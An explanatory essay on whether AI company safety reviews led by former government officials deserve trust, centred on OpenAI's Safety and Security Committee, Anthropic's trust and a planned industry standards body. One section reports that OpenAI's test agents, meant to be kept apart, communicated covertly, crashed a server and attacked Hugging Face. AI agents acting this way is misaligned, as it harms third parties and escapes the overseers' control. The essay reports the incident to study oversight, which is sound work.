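# The credibility of AI company safety reviews led by former government officials

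## What a company safety review is and why former officials are asked to lead one

A safety review is an organised examination, commissioned or run by a company, of whether its products or practices are safe enough. Oil companies, carmakers and banks have held them, often after something went badly wrong and often led by a retired public figure. After a fatal explosion in 2005, for example, BP chose a former US secretary of state to lead a panel on its American refineries. The developers of the most capable AI models (AI companies, or labs) now bring former officials into their own safety reviews. A former official here means anyone who has held a post in government, the military or a regulator.

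Outsiders care who reviews an AI company's safety because they cannot do it themselves. Many of the relevant details are confidential and take expertise to interpret, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, and the record of other industries gives good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". So someone has to examine the company from the inside and give a verdict that others can use. A former official in that role may add scrutiny, meaning review that can find problems the company would prefer not to find and force the company to fix or disclose them. Or the official may mainly add legitimacy, meaning outsiders' acceptance that the company is acting properly, whether or not it is.

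### Four forms of review

The phrase "safety review" covers arrangements that give the reviewer very different amounts of power. The terms below are typical, though individual companies depart from them.

| Form | Who appoints the reviewers | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing board committee | The board of directors, usually from its own members | The company | The full board; outsiders see what the company releases | The board, which can overrule management |
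| One-off review after an accident | The board or chief executive, sometimes under pressure from a regulator | Usually the company | The company, and the public if the terms promise it | The company, often after the reviewers have disbanded |
| Advisory panel | Usually management | The company, if anyone | Management, sometimes the board | Management, which can ignore the advice |
| Internal safety department | Management, by hiring staff | The company, through salaries | Managers, sometimes the board | Senior executives |

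A board committee is closest to real authority because directors can replace the chief executive. Its weak point is information, since many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier note in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). At OpenAI, for example, the Safety and Security Committee can, along with the full board, delay a model's release, but company leadership briefs it on the safety tests, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

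Reviewers who come in after an accident depend heavily on terms set before they arrived. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' risk practices, then worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days with a contractor from another research group. They focused on one week of the agents' behaviour. The review did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes (METR, 2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI, which is unusual for this kind of review.

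Advisory panels have the worst record in the AI industry. Google closed its external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. Schuett and colleagues observe that an ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything, so its influence depends on their goodwill.

An internal safety department has the opposite problem. Its staff work with the models every day and know more than an outside reviewer will learn in a week, but the managers whose decisions they question also set their pay and can dismiss them. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that a round of firings at OpenAI had exposed this danger. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and is hardly neutral, but nobody disputes that employees depend on their employer.

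Companies can use several forms of review at once. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The promises are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The company chooses the auditor, as it does an accident panel, but an auditor can start work before any accident has happened. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

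### Leading a review, sitting on one and advising one

The chair of a review usually has the most influence over which questions it pursues, which staff it hires and how the final report is worded. An ordinary member can argue, vote, dissent in writing or resign. An adviser answers questions chosen by someone else. Companies' announcements tend not to distinguish between these roles, because a famous name makes a similar impression in any of them.

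Former officials have advised OpenAI's safety committee and served on it, but have not chaired it. When the board formed the committee, OpenAI (2024) said it would consult outside experts, including two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee a few weeks later. Its first chair was a sitting director, followed by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning.

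Kolter still chaired the committee in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it from government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano had been a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) instead described him as the agency's former head, which would lead readers to give the appointment more official weight than it had.

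### What a career in government does and does not teach

A former regulator, strictly speaking, is a former official whose job included supervising the industry under review. They know how firms in that industry report incidents and where inspectors tend to look. Oil, aviation and banking have many former regulators, but AI has almost none because the United States has had no dedicated regulator for the most advanced models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, treated designing one as a task still ahead. CAISI is the closest equivalent, but companies submit their models to it voluntarily.

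The other backgrounds are more general. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour by the systems themselves, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. A general who has run an intelligence agency knows a lot about theft by foreign states and something about misuse, but would not have learned from that career how to tell whether a model will pursue the wrong goal. A diplomat can get people who disagree to sign the same document, which holds a divided panel together but can also weaken its conclusions.

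Judges have long experience weighing conflicting evidence and explaining their decisions in writing. But in court the opposing parties present the evidence, while in a company review most of it comes from the company itself. Prosecutors know how to question reluctant witnesses and work out who knew what and when, but they are used to having the power to compel documents and testimony, which a private reviewer lacks.

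None of these careers teaches anyone to design a test of an AI model or to judge whether its result will hold outside the test. That would be a handicap in any technical field, and it is worse in AI because, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Some former officials do have the technical knowledge. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, but as a researcher, before he went into government. A chair without such knowledge can bring in people who have it, but it then matters a good deal whether the chair or the company picks them.

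Still, the reviewer of an AI company need not be an engineer. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigations risk building the company's defence for it if they concentrate on a model's behaviour and pass over the design environment and management's decisions. If they are right, much of the work is finding out what managers knew and why they went ahead anyway. A former prosecutor may be better at that than a machine-learning professor. The work also takes time, and Schuett and colleagues doubt that a part-time board could review a company's risk management properly.

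### Why companies ask them

A company may recruit a former official for their skill and their knowledge of government. Dean Ball helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies before going to OpenAI to lead a team working on public policy and internal governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) observed that the company had gained "someone who knows government on their side".

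Hires of this kind are part of the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the industries that government oversees. People also move from industry into government. In April 2026, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, but then chose someone else.

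Critics of the revolving door fear that it leads to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on it, and one who has already left for a company may lobby former colleagues on its behalf. But movement between government and industry does not always lead to capture, and an industry can also capture a regulator whose staff never leave.

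A third reason is that a retired general or judge may be acceptable to far more people than an outside technical evaluator, even if they know far less about AI. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some of the outside groups that evaluate AI models have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Technical ability does not protect an evaluator from that kind of suspicion.

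Organisations can seek a well-known leader before deciding what powers that person will have. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the working group had considered several well-known figures for chief executive, while the body's enforcement powers remained unspecified.

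### What credibility means

A review is credible to the degree that its verdict should change an informed outsider's mind. Suppose an outsider thinks a company's safety practices are equally likely to be sound or unsound, and a panel would clear nine in ten companies with sound practices. A favourable verdict should raise the outsider's confidence that the practices are sound from 50% to only about 53% if the panel would also clear eight in ten unsound companies, but to about 82% if it would clear just two in ten. The difference depends entirely on how the panel would treat an unsound company, which readers of a favourable report cannot observe directly.

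Credibility in this sense is separate from the reviewer's integrity. An honest chair who examines only one week of events can report truthfully on that week, but outsiders will learn nothing about the month before it. A report by a reviewer with doubtful motives may still deserve belief if it includes enough evidence for others to check.

Credibility is different from public trust. Trust is the confidence people have in a review, while credibility is the confidence it deserves. Attacks on outside evaluators may lower trust in sound work, and an inflated job title can raise trust in a review without improving it.

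### Two hypotheses

There are two main accounts of what a former official contributes to a company safety review. In the first, the official brings skill, standing and a willingness to confront management. Someone with a finished career and a reputation to protect can ask for an embarrassing document, refuse to sign a weak report, or resign and attract press coverage. If this account is right, the panel would clear fewer unsound companies than one that management could ignore.

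On the second, the former official's name reassures outsiders while the company controls the result, which it can do without corrupting anyone. Brundage and colleagues found that AI companies could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outsiders' assessments of non-public information. An honest chair who works within those limits will write an accurate report, but only on what the company chose to show. Schuett and colleagues use "ethics washing" for the related practice of treating ethical principles mainly as public relations. The suspicion is common. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

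Both accounts can be true of the same review. A retired general might get a company to fix serious security holes, and the company might then cite the general's involvement to dismiss questions about how its models behave, which the general never examined. A former official's name reassures people only if the official has a record of independence, so even a company that wants only reassurance has to invite someone who could cause it trouble. Whether the review does more than reassure depends on how much freedom that person gets.

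### Signs that tell them apart

Outsiders cannot observe a review directly, but they can often find out its scope, what the reviewers had access to, what the company published, whether anyone could stop a release, and what changed afterwards.

The scope is usually the easiest part of a review to check, because the reviewers or the company tend to state it. If it covers management's decisions as well as a model's behaviour, the company has accepted a risk of embarrassment. A narrow scope may have an innocent cause, such as a lack of time, but a favourable verdict then applies only to what the reviewers examined.

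Access is harder to judge, since companies can promise more than they provide. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said outside researchers would get "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. A useful standard for comparison is the list drawn up by Brundage and colleagues, which covers the models' internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

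Readers of a published review should look for who decided what to release. When OpenAI set up its safety committee in 2024, it promised the public an update on the recommendations it adopted. Outsiders cannot tell from such an update how many recommendations the company rejected. Some secrecy is legitimate, and even Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish redacted summaries if the board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report.

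Reviewers who can stop a release have more power over the company than those who can only advise against it, but having that power on paper is weak evidence by itself that they would use it. If a committee has never delayed a release, either the models were ready every time or its members were unwilling to object, and it is impossible to tell which from the record alone.

A company's actions after a review are the most telling sign of the review's credibility, and the slowest to appear. They are easy to misread, because a company can accept recommendations that match what it already planned to do. Changes that require it to spend money or time, or give up control, are better evidence, as is its conduct the next time it wants something the reviewers would oppose. Axon, which makes Tasers, had kept an AI ethics board for three years when it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools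 without consulting the board first, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

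## Current and former officials in the safety oversight of AI companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the best place in the AI industry to look for those signs. Two state attorneys general have written its powers into agreements with the company, and its chair has answered questions about it under oath. Its members have included a retired general and an adviser who was still working for the US government when he joined. Other companies have also recruited former officials, but often for jobs that give them no say over whether a model is safe to release.

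### The committee's first review

When OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, six of its nine members worked for the company and so were reviewing work that they or their colleagues had done. They were Sam Altman, the chief executive and a director, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The other three members were directors. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's safeguards over 90 days, while the company trained its next major model.

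Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command until earlier that year, joined OpenAI's board in June and so became a full member of the committee. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, and John Carlin, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, were only consultants, and OpenAI noted that Joyce was already advising it on security. Their backgrounds were better suited to reviewing the company's defences than its models. OpenAI did not say what it asked the two consultants to look at, and it did not mention them when it reported the review's results in September.

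OpenAI published recommendations in five areas and said it was adopting them. Some were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had broken them. For example, it would "look for more ways" to explain its safety work and "explore more opportunities" for independent testing. The security plans were more specific. OpenAI would hire more people for its round-the-clock security teams, restrict employees' access to information, and consider setting up a centre where AI companies could share information about threats. If Nakasone influenced the review, one would expect his influence to show in these plans, but the announcement doesn't connect him to any particular recommendation. OpenAI also promised a single framework with defined criteria for launching a model, which the committee would have to approve.

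Management lost the most from the recommendation about the committee itself. Altman left the committee, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, and the employees were no longer listed as members. That left four directors from outside the company: Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Zico Kolter as chair. Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board only in August, according to OpenAI (2024). The new committee also gained the power to delay releases.

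OpenAI's review ended with the chief executive's removal from the committee that conducted it, so it is hard to dismiss as a formality. But OpenAI published only the committee's recommendations, without saying what it had found wrong. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* also questioned how independent the committee could be when every member sat on OpenAI's board. It compared the committee with Meta's Oversight Board, whose members hold no other position at Meta and whose rulings on online content the company must follow. The comparison is fair up to a point. OpenAI's committee may be independent of the chief executive, but it is not independent of the board.

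### Its powers since 2025

For its first year the committee's authority came from the board, which could have taken it back. That became harder in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected. In return for not doing so, they obtained commitments that the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out in nearly the same terms:

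- The committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety and security across OpenAI, in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
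- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

California's agreement also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under the agreement, the attorney general must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

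The clause about risk thresholds matters because management writes the thresholds. Without that clause, management could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed. The agreements are less clear about what happens before a release. They let the committee oversee development, but the only drastic step they name is halting a release, and OpenAI's worst known incident happened during internal tests of unreleased models.

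Outsiders cannot check how far the approval right extends, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor a definition of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, has asked it to publish both. Others doubted that the Foundation would use its powers at all. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the critic Weissman called its control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

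### Two delays

Kolter partly answered that criticism in court. In November 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel…* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that Kolter said the committee could request delays to releases. He would not say whether it had, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he testified in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

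Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence that the committee does more than lend the company its members' names. Delays cost the company money, and Kolter was under oath. But he had an interest in presenting his committee as effective, and he did not say which models it delayed, for how long or why. Management may not have pushed back because it accepts the committee's authority, or because the committee has never asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse. Kolter also did not say whether Nakasone was behind either request, so his testimony is stronger evidence about the committee than about former officials.

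Staffing is a more persistent worry, because part-time directors need someone to read the test results before management summarises them. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. In September 2026 Calvin signed a report by Not For Private Gain, which could find no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff. Encode has its own quarrel with OpenAI, which subpoenaed Calvin during the Musk case. Still, the campaign's report lists the committee's power to halt releases among the commitments OpenAI has kept.

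If the committee does lack staff, the company may not be the only one to blame. Under California's agreement, the company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. But almost all of that board's members, including Nakasone, are also directors of the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can stop the company's products from going on sale.

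### The committee and the hacking of Hugging Face

OpenAI staff saw several warning signs before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The chronology that Not For Private Gain assembled from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports begins on 12 May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the test the agents were taking, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

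Any of these events might have justified a call to the committee, but it is not publicly known whether anyone made one. This is the most important gap in the committee's record, because the answer would show whether the committee was told and let the tests go on, or was not told because the managers it depends on did not recognise a serious problem.

The committee's later actions are known only from OpenAI's own statements. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", and would publish a technical report, which it did on 26 August. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI was tightening its controls, even if this slowed research, and regularly briefing the committee on them. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by 10 September, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI announces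 that a well-known AI doomer is joining its board* (2026), a Chinese news report, and OpenAI did not answer questions about his views.

A committee that says nothing leaves the public to take the company's word for what it did, though there may be good reasons for the silence. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, and managers may speak more frankly to directors who do not repeat what they hear.

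Within weeks, the committee faced its next big decision, on the release of OpenAI's new model, Astra. OpenAI had made a preliminary judgement that Astra might have "critical" hacking capabilities, the top level in its own risk framework. On 18 August, it announced that it would adopt new safeguards, revise the framework and slow some of its training in the meantime. Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework dated from April 2025 and still did not specify safeguards for a model at that level. OpenAI released Astra in early September. Since the committee has the final say on releases, it must have either approved this one or chosen not to stop it. It may have insisted on some of the new safeguards first, but it has not said so.

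In October, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee, which depends partly on the company's staff, and to two other oversight bodies. Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. They asked OpenAI to keep outside auditors inside the company, protect its ability to monitor what its models are thinking, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. The letter is their own account of the dispute, and they acknowledge that there are "various versions of events". They deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms at the time.

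The complaint matters to the committee's work, whoever is right about the dismissals. OpenAI said in 2024 that members would hear regularly from its safety and security teams as well as from its leaders. Hearing from those teams is the members' main protection against a misleading briefing, but it only works if employees think they can speak safely. OpenAI did later let in outside evaluators from four organisations, and described the programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November.

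### Paul Christiano's two jobs

Paul Christiano joined the SSC on 9 September 2026. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, before going to work for the government. Along with his place on the SSC, the OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on its own board and the right to attend the company's board meetings without a vote. He is therefore in much the same position as Kolter, able to see what the company's directors see without being one of them.

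Christiano was still in government when he was appointed. The Foundation's announcement described him in the present tense as a senior adviser at CAISI, and a note at the foot of the page said that in that role he would "recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The conflict of interest was clear, because CAISI examines the models of OpenAI and its competitors. Without the recusal, Christiano would have been testing those models for the government while overseeing safety for one of the companies.

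Christiano's promise to recuse himself covers tests of all companies' models, not just OpenAI's. Had it covered only OpenAI's, he could still have judged its rivals, and a bad result for a rival could help OpenAI. But evaluating models is CAISI's central task, so the government was keeping an expert on model evaluation who could no longer do it. Recusal also applies only to future work. Christiano had already worked on government tests of advanced models, including tests of capabilities that matter for national security, and he still had knowledge of other companies' systems. The note does not address that knowledge, or what he would do if the SSC had to discuss OpenAI's dealings with CAISI. US conflict-of-interest law also limits what serving officials can do, regardless of what a company announces.

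It is unclear whether he still has the government job. A Chinese report on 24 September called him an adviser to CAISI, but Axios had written about the post in the past tense two weeks earlier. He is best described as a serving official at the time of his appointment.

The appointment also helped OpenAI meet a deadline. The 2025 agreements required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment marking the first anniversary of the deal, acknowledged that Christiano's appointment met the requirement about six weeks early. It added that only two of the eleven directors were now independent of the company's board in this way, and that the timing looked like a public relations move after the uproar over the Hugging Face attack.

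Even so, OpenAI could have chosen someone less worried about the risks of AI. On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the danger significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He also wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

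He in effect asked people not to treat his name as evidence. Few reviewers say this, and it is good advice, but his name still reassures people. In its announcement, the Foundation called him "an independent voice" and presented his government service as a qualification, but did not say whether he still had any financial interest in OpenAI from his years as an employee.

His warnings have grown stronger since. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. About a week later, as reported in Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts the risk of an AI takeover…* (2026), he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also said companies should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had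 recently got far enough into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their algorithmic work, and that fixing this could take six to twelve months. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not reporting the board's views.

Two months into the job, he was still free to contradict his own company in public, as one would hope of a reviewer with a reputation of his own. This is some evidence for the more favourable account of what such people contribute. It is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI already knew his opinions when it chose him, and it is easier to tolerate a critic than to do what he asks. A pause in work on algorithms, which he has publicly asked for, would be better evidence. He told the podcast that a pause would probably happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, but did not say where anyone stood.

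### Anthropic's trust, and jobs that are not oversight

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, is a small group of outside trustees with no financial stake in the company. They elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees do not approve releases, but they have a strong, slower influence on safety by choosing directors, who can replace the chief executive. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

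Former officials have served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from the start. Jason Matheny, one of the first five trustees, had run a research agency for the US intelligence services and worked in the Biden White House. He left within months to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research institute he headed. Richard Fontaine, who had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, became a trustee in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in early 2026.

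Christiano was also among the first five. He left in 2024 to join the government's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Within about three years, he helped oversee Anthropic, worked on testing models for the government, and joined the board of Anthropic's main rival. His career gives critics of the revolving door a very strong example. But each move took him from one oversight post to another, and very few people have the technical knowledge to do this work.

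Most former officials who join AI companies explain the company to governments or help it sell to them, rather than oversee it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic set up a council of former senators and national security officials to advise it on government uses of AI. The simplest test of whether a job is oversight is whether the person can stop a release, or can choose or remove someone who can.

| Person | Government career | Post taken at an AI company | Power over releases |
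|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA | Member of OpenAI's SSC, 2024 | Shares the committee's power to halt them |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser at CAISI | Member of OpenAI's SSC, 2026 | Shares the committee's power to halt them |
| Rob Joyce and John Carlin | NSA; Justice Department | Consultants to OpenAI's SSC, 2024 | None |
| Richard Fontaine | State Department; National Security Council | Trustee of Anthropic's trust, 2025 | Indirect, through the choice of directors |
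| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister | Senior adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, 2025 | None |
| George Osborne | UK finance minister | Head of OpenAI's work with national governments, from 2026 | None |
| Joel Kaplan | White House deputy chief of staff | Head of global affairs at Meta, 2025 | None from that post |

The presence of the people in the lower rows is not evidence about a model's safety, though they may know as much about government as those in the upper rows, and some are more famous. Even in the upper rows, nobody leads the body they sit on, so their record is weak evidence of what a former official would do as chair.

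### New seats to fill

AI companies will soon need more people for this kind of work. Six of them made four commitments to the White House in a September 2026 accord, which set no dates. In December they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The safety teams and auditors are due by 31 December. Stan reported that each company is also to announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls by that day, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to convene an independent board committee by the January deadline to review whether it is complying.

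OpenAI already has a committee that could do this. A company without one would have about eight weeks from the announcement to find independent directors, explain the new standards to them and hold a meeting. A retired general or regulator available at short notice would be an obvious choice. But a company could keep its promise by holding one meeting where well-known people listened to a presentation.

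The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning will also need leaders. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and plan to launch it by early 2027.

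According to Stan, SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Unlike FINRA, which answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, SAFA would have no government oversight. The companies originally wanted such oversight but gave up when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

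Several former officials are on the list of possible leaders. Li Jia (2026), summarising The Information's story for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, named Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to President Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The working group had also discussed David Friedberg, an investor. It was considering Christiano and Beth Barnes, the head of METR, as scientific advisers. Nobody had yet formally approached some of these people, and some may no longer have been under consideration, so the list is better evidence of what the companies are looking for than of who will get the job.

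The group seems to want leaders whom both political parties would accept. Krishnan and Prabhakar worked for rival administrations, and Rice is a Republican with long experience of negotiation. None of the three is known for testing AI models, which may be why the group also wanted scientific advisers. That division of labour could work if the scientists could publish findings that the leaders disliked, but the reported plans do not cover this.

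Christiano's inclusion on the list shows how few people fill these roles. If he took the position and kept his others, he would help set the standards for OpenAI's models, help oversee OpenAI's compliance with them, and possibly also advise the government agency that tests the models. The working group had not decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the testing, and some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do it alone.

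Other companies have reasons to be suspicious. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from the industry, and the founders would write the rules that decide which models need testing. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group with similar aims, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation. Appointing a former secretary of state to lead SAFA would make it look much more like a regulator, whether or not it could punish the companies that funded it.

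## What economic theory says a former official's name can prove

A company that asks a former secretary of state to lead a safety review hopes outsiders will draw a conclusion from the name. Two areas of economic research help determine what they should conclude. One studies the revolving door between government and industry, particularly how the prospect of an industry job affects officials while they are still in government. The other studies certifiers, such as auditors and credit-rating agencies, that are paid by the companies they judge.

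### Four accounts of the revolving door

The exchange account treats a job in industry as payment for leniency in office. It grew out of Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Stigler cited American truck weight limits from the early 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry twice as much if it served only one railway station and so did not compete with the trains. He was thinking more of politicians than regulators, and suggested that companies could reward a congressman by giving business to his law firm. Later economists applied the idea to regulators' careers. Brezis and Weiss (1997) called it "an implicit bribe" when a job after government pays more than the official could earn elsewhere.

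The company in such a bargain gets the lenient decision first, and could then save money by hiring nobody. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why it might hire the official anyway. In the paper's model, an expert at a government agency looks for evidence that a product is unsafe, and can hide what they find. Each expert serves only once, but the company is always there, and later experts can see whether it hired the ones who kept quiet. A company that cares enough about the future will hire them, to show the next expert that it rewards leniency. It couldn't show this with bribes, because they have to stay secret. Nobody has to propose a deal, so there is no evidence of one.

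If the company deals with the agency only once, its promise isn't credible and the revolving door does no harm in this model. So far, reviews of AI companies have been closer to one-off events. That will change as six companies hire auditors and a new standards body begins to certify them, because each auditor will be able to see how the companies treated earlier auditors.

The skill account also assumes that regulators want industry jobs, but it predicts the opposite behaviour. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argues that a regulator who wants such a job may enforce the rules aggressively to show companies how well she knows their business. What she learns to get the job also makes her a better regulator in the meantime. Che adds that even corruption can have a useful side effect, because a regulator who hopes to sell her silence must first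 find something worth hiding, and the deal may then fall through. A study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives the skill account some support. De Chiara and Schwarz report that it found a weak link between tougher enforcement and later jobs at law firms.

Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, also defends the practice, but on the ground that it helps regulators and companies cooperate. When utility managers and their regulators serve fixed terms that end together, companies have very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and later jobs in the industry can sustain cooperation, because each side can respond to the other's past actions.

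Both defences depend on what companies want from the officials they hire. If they want people who are good at finding faults, ambitious officials will practise finding them. But a company may also hire a former inspector to learn how to hide faults from the next inspector.

In the access account, the company buys contacts and inside knowledge. Brezis (2017), in *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door*, calls these "bureaucratic capital" and argues that trading them distorts the economy even though it is lawful. The official need not have done the company any favours while in office, but they do gain from complicated rules, which make their knowledge more valuable. George Osborne's job running OpenAI's work with national governments fits this account better than the other three.

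Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that an industry can influence regulators without any bargain, because regulators tend to trust people they see as their own kind, defer to people of higher status, and adopt the views of people they know socially. He describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the banking regulator they worked for.

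Status can affect both how the public receives a company review and how the reviewer conducts it. Kwak cites research on a society where people listened more to great turtle hunters on all subjects, although skill at hunting turtles is little evidence of political judgement. In the same way, the public may defer to a retired general about AI models, while the general defers to the company's star researchers.

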